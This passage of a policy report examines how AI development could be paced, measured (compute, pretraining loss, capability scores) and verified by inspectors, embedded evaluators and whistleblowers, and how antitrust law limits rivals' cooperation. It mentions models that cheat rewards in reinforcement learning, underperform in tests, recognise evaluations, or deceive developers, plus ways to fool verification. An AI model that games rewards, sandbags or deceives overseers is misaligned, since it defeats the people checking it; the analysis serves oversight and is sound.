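Lifland thinks even two years would be too short, because learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will probably take many years. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The talks would use up some of the American lead, so a government that followed this plan would need to decide beforehand how many months it was willing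 to lose.

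## What a limit on AI progress would measure

Anthropic's wait lasts 14 days, and the August pauses lasted until each company judged its own repairs good enough. A limit could instead apply to the models themselves or to the research that produces them. The table compares six quantities that developers or governments could limit.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Who can see it | How to get round it | Risk it tracks best |
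|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations used to train one model | The developer and, roughly, its cloud provider | Use better methods, distillation or more inference | Large new general-purpose models |
| Total research compute | Add up training, experiments and AI agents used for research | The developer and, roughly, whoever owns the chips | Label research as customer business | Self-improvement inside a company |
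| Pretraining loss | Test the model's predictions on unseen text | The developer, or an auditor with access | Spoil some predictions, or rely on reinforcement learning | Stronger base models |
| Capability score | Combine results from many benchmarks | Anyone who can use the model | Underperform in tests | Misuse of general skills |
| Share of research done by AI | Study agent logs, task results and staff surveys | The developer | Have people sign off AI's work | Recursive self-improvement |
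| Elapsed time | Check dates in training records | The developer, and outsiders after release | Redefine when training ended or which models count | None directly |

### Limits on compute

Training compute is relatively easy to check, and four jurisdictions already use it as a legal threshold, but a model trained with more compute isn't always more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was the better model, yet a cap set between the two models' training compute would have allowed it and blocked GPT-4.5.

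Total research compute also includes experiments and the AI agents that help researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that leading AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, whose compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. A limit on the total would cover a company that improved its models through thousands of small experiments. But the same agent can write code for a customer or for the developer's next model, and an outsider who sees only how heavily the chips are used can't tell which.

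### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. The tester gives the model the start of a text, looks up the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next, and repeats this through the whole text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

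Each p is the probability of one correct token, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a test has three tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.77. A better model that gives them 90%, 60% and 35% has a loss of 0.56.

Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For the first model it is about 2.2, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

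### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers would commit not to train models below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

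*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its internal source code. The losses below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
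|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Nobody has a formula for predicting which ability will appear at which loss, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about the loss at which models become dangerous.

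The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had disclosed, leaving out its internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

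The change may be partly a measurement effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts a text into 250 tokens instead of 300, the average loss per token rises from 0.80 to 0.96 even though the predictions are equally good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its figures would understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

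Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures for pacing and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Each company uses its own test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

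Faisal presents the reply as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. Kaplan's wording is milder, since he describes drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to mitigate. Both companies think loss is worth tracking, but they disagree about how much limiting it would achieve.

A fixed loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it automatically accounts for better training methods. These methods produce a lower loss with the same amount of compute, so officials would have to keep lowering a compute cap to get the same effect.

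### What a loss limit would miss

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. A limit on pretraining loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would probably have allowed nearly all of that progress, except GPT-4.5. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules built around pretraining would weaken as companies turned to reasoning. He also thought gains from pretraining might be running out, but OpenAI's 2026 figures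 contradict this, so a limit now needs to cover both pretraining and reasoning.

Anthropic worries that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, because it would be the best remaining way to improve a model. Pretraining mostly teaches a model to imitate text, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Anthropic and OpenAI both had to pause reinforcement learning in August for safety reasons. A limit that shifted more effort into reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous at the same loss.

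Larsen, Lifland and Westover think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). That system could then help build smarter ones without breaking a limit on pre-training perplexity.

Companies could also keep discovering better training methods during a freeze and use them all when it ended. If methods improved threefold in a year and a company's training compute grew fivefold, its first run after a one-year freeze would be equivalent to using 15 times the compute of its last run before it. Thieves could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into pretraining methods too, but they still support the simple version because the delay gives safety researchers more time and officials could lift the limit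 in small steps.

A company could also deliberately worsen its model's score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Whenever the correct token contains a Z, the model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the model's loss infinite. A subtler version might give a probability of one in a million to 1% of correct tokens. That would raise its loss from 0.76 to 0.89, which is close to GPT-4's, but leave most of its work unaffected. An auditor could look for suspicious errors in individual predictions, read the training code, or train the model briefly to see whether the missing ability returned.

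A capability score would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. But such a score is available only after training, and a 10-point gain may mean something different at 130 than at 150. Averaging can also hide a dangerous skill in an otherwise ordinary model. Developers now have good reason to do well on benchmarks, but a limit would give them a reason to do badly, for instance by testing a model without its best tools.

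### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, the most direct thing to measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy already does this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay depend partly on this threshold.

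METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

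METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

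When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, this implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

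Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is reasonable because the best evidence of faster research is often the research itself. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them.

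The assessment also shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit at exactly twice the old rate. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the "dramatic" threshold has been crossed too.

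### OpenAI's figures and other possible causes

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks agent use and its cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and OpenAI's capability scores. Udinmwen reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems.

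These figures describe activity, which can grow much faster than progress. A team might run twice as many experiments but test worse ideas. In an earlier post in the series, from September, OpenAI said that its overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A limit on the share of research done by AI would therefore need to define "share" carefully, because AI might write 90% of the code but make few of the decisions, or the reverse.

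A faster trend can also have causes other than automated research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, and it came before AI agents did much research. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the earlier acceleration, and METR's estimate is of a further one.

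METR itself thinks other factors contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which attributed the unusually large gains in Claude Mythos Preview to human research after interviewing the people involved. Anthropic kept the details secret, so its claim is as hard for outsiders to check as METR's redacted evidence.

The sharp fall in the loss of OpenAI's models could likewise come from larger training runs, better methods or both. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. If each model's loss were close to what the old methods would reach with the same compute, larger training runs would explain the fall. If newer models' losses were much lower than that, OpenAI must have found better methods, though the plot would not show whether people or AI had found them.

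### What a combined measure would need

A workable limit would set thresholds for several of these quantities and apply when a model or company crossed any one of them. Suppose developers agreed on a minimum loss of 0.70 and a maximum capability score. A new o3 with a loss of 0.80 could still exceed the capability limit, while a new base model with a loss of 0.69 would break the loss limit before reinforcement learning began. Separate tests for hacking and biology would catch a model that was dangerous in one field and average elsewhere.

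The loss test would need a shared set of texts that no developer could train on. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the tokenizer problem. The capability tests should use fully post-trained models, with the tools and thinking time that a customer or the company's own researchers would have. A cap on total research compute would slow the build-up of unused methods.

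Research acceleration would work better as a warning than as a precise limit, and the agreement would have to settle who bears the burden of proof. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would stop Anthropic if a company had to stop once an assessor couldn't rule out a doubling, but not if the assessor had to show that progress had at least doubled. The first rule seems safer for a danger that could be hard to reverse, but it would penalise companies for uncertain data as well as for fast progress. They might respond by collecting better data or by lobbying against the rule.

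Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed a limit and when people understand AI well enough to relax it. Larsen and colleagues note that OpenAI's proposal does not name anyone to do this. Until it does, each company would make those decisions about its own models.

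## Checking that a limit is being kept

To check that a limit on AI development is being kept, inspectors need to find out where all the large data centres are, what the declared ones are computing, and whether people inside the companies report honestly. A developer that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so inspecting declared data centres carefully achieves little if a company can build a secret one.

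*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check one another's AI work. It adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and draws on interviews with 18 experts. It covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning what thousands of advanced chips can do over several months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on ordinary computers. It would also require more precise methods, because a small violation is hard to tell from measurement error.

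Testing the products that companies sell would be simpler, but it would miss models that a company uses only internally. A dishonest company might also recognise the tests and give the inspectors specially prepared answers. Even a finished model's real answers reveal little about how the company trained it.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A chip register compares the number of chips that factories report making with the number that owners report holding, to find how many are unaccounted for. It would have to be extremely accurate, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs the equivalent of only about 29,000 H100s, or 0.07% of the world's total of about 44 million. If 1% of chips were unaccounted for, the missing chips would be enough for 15 such runs at once. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling is right, the chips already diverted to China would be enough for 38. Missing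 chips may be broken or spread among thousands of owners, so a gap in the register doesn't prove that a secret data centre exists. Location checks built into chips could narrow the gap.

Other methods look for the building. The sizes in the table are rough judgements that assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling.

| Method | Smallest site it would probably reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
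| Chip register | A few chips | Misses chips that nobody registered |
| Electricity records | Tens of megawatts, or tens of thousands of H100s | Factories and ordinary data centres use as much, and some sites generate their own power |
| Satellite images | About 100 megawatts, or 70,000 H100s | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Intelligence agencies | Any size, with luck | Unpredictable, and other countries may not believe the findings |

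Satellites are most useful during construction, when repeated pictures show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. They reveal less when a developer converts an existing factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They rate intelligence gathering through human sources, intercepted messages and hacking more highly, because a state can do it without its rival's permission.

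Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site small enough to escape notice will hold more computing power each year. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites to detect the same training run.

### Recomputing samples of a training run

Finding a data centre doesn't tell an inspector what it is calculating. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model. The method has four main steps:

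1. Each AI chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. Changing the weights changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.
2. The developer keeps a training record for each model, including the data, the program, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. The developer must match each fingerprint to a point in a training run it has declared.
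4. The inspector takes a saved copy, repeats a short stretch of the training with the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

A developer that secretly trained a banned model would have fingerprints it could not explain. If it invented a training record to explain them, the inspector could repeat the training from that record, and the result should not match the fingerprints. Once the inspector trusts the record, they can use it to see how much compute the run used and what data went into it. Repeating the training on a small cluster that both sides have secured can protect the developer's secrets.

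The inspector doesn't need to check every chip. The chance of catching a violation is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f × q)^n

Here f is the share of chips that took part in the violation, q is the chance that such a chip logged it, and n is the number of chips the inspector examines. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and every chip's log works, so q is 1. The table compares a secret run on 29,000 chips with one on 1,000.

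| Chips inspected | Chance of catching a run on 29,000 chips | Chance of catching a run on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1% |
| 50 | 77% | 5% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The chance of detecting a violation depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total number, so the same sample size would work in a much larger country if the violation were proportionally larger too. If only half of the chips used in the run had logged it, an inspector would have to examine 100 chips instead of 50 to have the same 77% chance of detecting it.

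Sampling also makes repeating the training cheaper. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 20 of them. That takes 2% of the original compute, or 580 H100s for 100 days, and costs about $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the developer faked a tenth of the segments, the inspector has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If it faked only 1%, the chance falls to 18%, and the inspector would have to repeat about a quarter of the run to raise it to 95%, although a developer that can fake only 1% of its record cannot hide much training there.

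The logs and the repeated training both have unsolved problems. A chip's owner might alter the software that writes the log, and the H100's protection against this is probably too weak. Two clusters can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to allow for small differences, and a developer could try to hide something within them. Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems includes better tests for data and code designed to fool the inspector.

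They also think the method could extend to inference, which inspectors would need to check if there were a limit on AI agents doing research. The company would then have to store its models' inputs and outputs, much of which belong to customers, so that inspectors could rerun some of the computation.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job. Three are technical:

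- Security features in the chip would record what programs and models it runs. Some of these features are already common because they protect customers from hackers, but they would need to withstand the chip's owner too. Insecure chips might need replacing.
- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips and check that it fits the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
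- Sensors would measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much the chips had calculated. Inspectors would compare this total with the declared jobs.

Small projects are hard to catch because the sensors have a margin of error. If the sensors were accurate to within 5% at a site with 100,000 H100s, they could miss work on 5,000 chips. Those chips would need about 580 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

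Governments could also check a limit through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, so they could start soon. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

Layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all three about 6% of the time. But if one compromised supplier made parts for both the chips and the network taps, those two layers could fail together.

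Engineers had not built or stress-tested many of these systems when Baker and colleagues wrote about them in July 2025. The researchers expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, and they recommend pilot projects and attempts to defeat the designs. They also warn that the inspections could leak company secrets or concentrate power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

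Embedded evaluators can begin work without new chips. Outside assessors used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures. An assessor who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors it everywhere staff use it.

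In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment, workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

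These terms are a clear improvement on those of an earlier METR engagement, in which Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything it liked (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic used neither power, but readers of a favourable review had to take METR's word for that.

OpenAI took a different approach in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a defined project: Apollo, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

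Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The nonprofit's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will review the company's internal alignment tests. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

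| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
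| Right to publish | Yes, without a veto | Yes, except results on models used only inside OpenAI | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |

Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would see any findings about internal models that the public could not.

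That restriction matters for recursive self-improvement, which could happen entirely inside a company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's. He still welcomes the choice of assessors, except for Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

The announced projects at OpenAI concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. Checking a limit on development would be a separate and in some ways easier task. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for instance, METR would need the date when training ended and records showing which staff and AI agents had used the new model since then. Six people could plausibly do that. They could also publish whether Anthropic had kept the limit without revealing how it trained the model, so redactions would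 weaken the report less than they weakened METR's assessment of research speed.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

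The point about authority, which Karpf also raised, is the most serious. A bank cannot choose its government examiner, withhold records it considers too sensitive, or end the inspection after a bad report. Anthropic could legally end METR's access, although that would attract a lot of attention. The company plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A law guaranteeing access would answer much of Gyges's criticism, but it would not remove the social ties.

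METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential in the United States. Outsiders, including rival developers, can read METR's conclusions and see where Anthropic withheld evidence. A rival needs that information to decide whether to keep its own side of an agreement.

Evaluators' findings also have to affect companies' decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give them little weight. An agreement could require a company to stop disputed work until it has answered the evaluator's finding.

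Other developers have given METR access on a smaller scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google and Meta gave it access to their most capable internal models, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI did not participate.

### Whistleblowers

A company can hide work from evaluators but not from the engineers doing it. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With ten people, it is 40%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are probably too high for a company that selects a loyal team and too low for one where many staff already object.

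Baker and colleagues favour narrow, private channels that would let staff report a breach to an inspector without publishing company secrets. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report serious AI dangers to the authorities. An international agreement would also need to protect people whose own government was breaking the rules, which is much harder.

### Which limits inspectors could check

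If a company cooperates, evaluators could already check its waiting periods, training dates, pretraining loss and training compute. If it rents its chips, they could also compare its records with its cloud provider's bills. These checks would work well against careless or mildly dishonest companies. A limit on research acceleration is much harder to check, because METR's estimate of the acceleration remained very uncertain even with the access METR had.

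Inspectors would not be able to verify a training limit between rival states with confidence for at least a few more years. They would first need an accurate chip register, trusted clusters for repeating calculations, and chips or sensors that withstand tampering. Until then, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could provide some evidence, probably enough to expose a very large secret project but not to rule out a medium-sized one. Verifying limits on inference for AI research would probably take longer still, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from customers' work.

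Small projects, such as fine-tuning, specialised biology models, and open-weight models running on a few dozen chips, would escape these checks almost entirely. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in this because it limits government intrusion, but they acknowledge that a frontier model could be dangerous even at small scale. Secure chips and network taps might eventually track every copy of such a model, provided its weights had never leaked.

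As training methods improve, the projects that inspectors can safely ignore will also get smaller. If the compute required fell to a third in a year, the 5,000 chips hidden by a 5% sensor error could train an equally capable model in about 190 days instead of 580.

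## Shared safety work between competitors and the limits set by competition law

Rival AI developers already share some information about dangers, and two of them have tested each other's models. An agreement to slow down would go much further and could be illegal even if inspectors could reliably verify it. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less and has no clear exception for safety.

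### What rivals already do together

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI developers launched in July 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is not a member, nor is any start-up. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information voluntarily. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very little is public about how this works. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, quotes a later Forum brief on the flaws developers could report, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data). Outsiders cannot tell whether the sharing has prevented any harm.

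In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

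The results came too late to affect the release of any of these models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left unreleased models out of the exercise because they feared regulators. They also had a commercial reason not to show each other their next products.

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information through the Forum about competitors who copy their models by distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Sharing this information helps because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts. If a developer sends similar prompts through 1,000 accounts at each of three companies, the accounts may just look like busy customers to each company, but matching network addresses or prompts across the companies could reveal a single operation. The companies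 can compare hashes, short codes calculated from the prompts, without showing each other the text.

Forum members have been cautious so far. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, also reports a White House official's view that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If that is right, sharing information about how to identify distillation did not prevent one of the most important cases of it.

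### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The companies said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

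They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is closer to coordinated restraint than anything the Forum has announced, though it limits only a narrow set of dangerous knowledge.

Days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement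 as part of a joint effort with the government to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts do not apply those words literally. They sort agreements between competitors into two main groups.

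Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning banned outright. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output lose even if they had good motives and nobody can show that customers suffered. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

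Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, neither company violates it. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies said and did, even if they signed nothing.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. Private parties can recover three times their losses. If a joint slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less to 10 million people for six months, their losses would be $120 million, and the companies could owe $360 million. A company's lawyers therefore have to consider other possible lawsuits even if the current administration approves of the plan.

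### Four kinds of cooperation

The table gives a judgement of how American law would probably treat four kinds of safety work.

| Cooperation | Likely legal test | Risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Weighing of effects | Low | Adding prices, customer details or release plans |
| Testing each other's models | Weighing of effects | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Letting product teams see a rival's results |
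| A common release standard | Usually weighing of effects | Moderate | Agreeing on dates, or on tests that shut out small firms |
| An agreed pause | Possibly an outright ban | High | A direct contract between competitors to stop work |

If Anthropic finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards on Google's model as well as its own, telling Google does not reduce competition between them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared in 2014 that antitrust should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress added an antitrust exemption in 2015. Both measures were designed for conventional threats such as malicious network addresses, so the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies to explicitly cover jailbreaks and similar flaws in AI models.

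**Joint testing.** A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival is about to sell and roughly when. The two could reduce this problem by hiring an outside evaluator to test both models and give each developer only its own results. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also offers some protection, since it requires courts to weigh the effects of qualifying joint research and can limit damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. According to a Just Security article, the Act suits formal contracts better than urgent exchanges between researchers.

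Suppose five developers adopt a common standard under which they release a model only after it has withstood 1,000 hours of attempts to extract instructions for a biological weapon. Buyers would get a safer product, and American courts accept many industry standards. But the standard would delay any company whose model failed, and a start-up might be unable to afford the test. The agreement would be easier to defend under competition law if an independent body ran the tests, any developer could take part, and each company could release its model as soon as it passed.

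Under competition law, agreeing on a waiting time before release is riskier than agreeing on a test. A Just Security article describes companies that would like to give the government more than 30 days to examine each new model but fear that rivals would use the time to get ahead. If they all promised a longer wait, a court could treat this as an agreement to keep products off the market.

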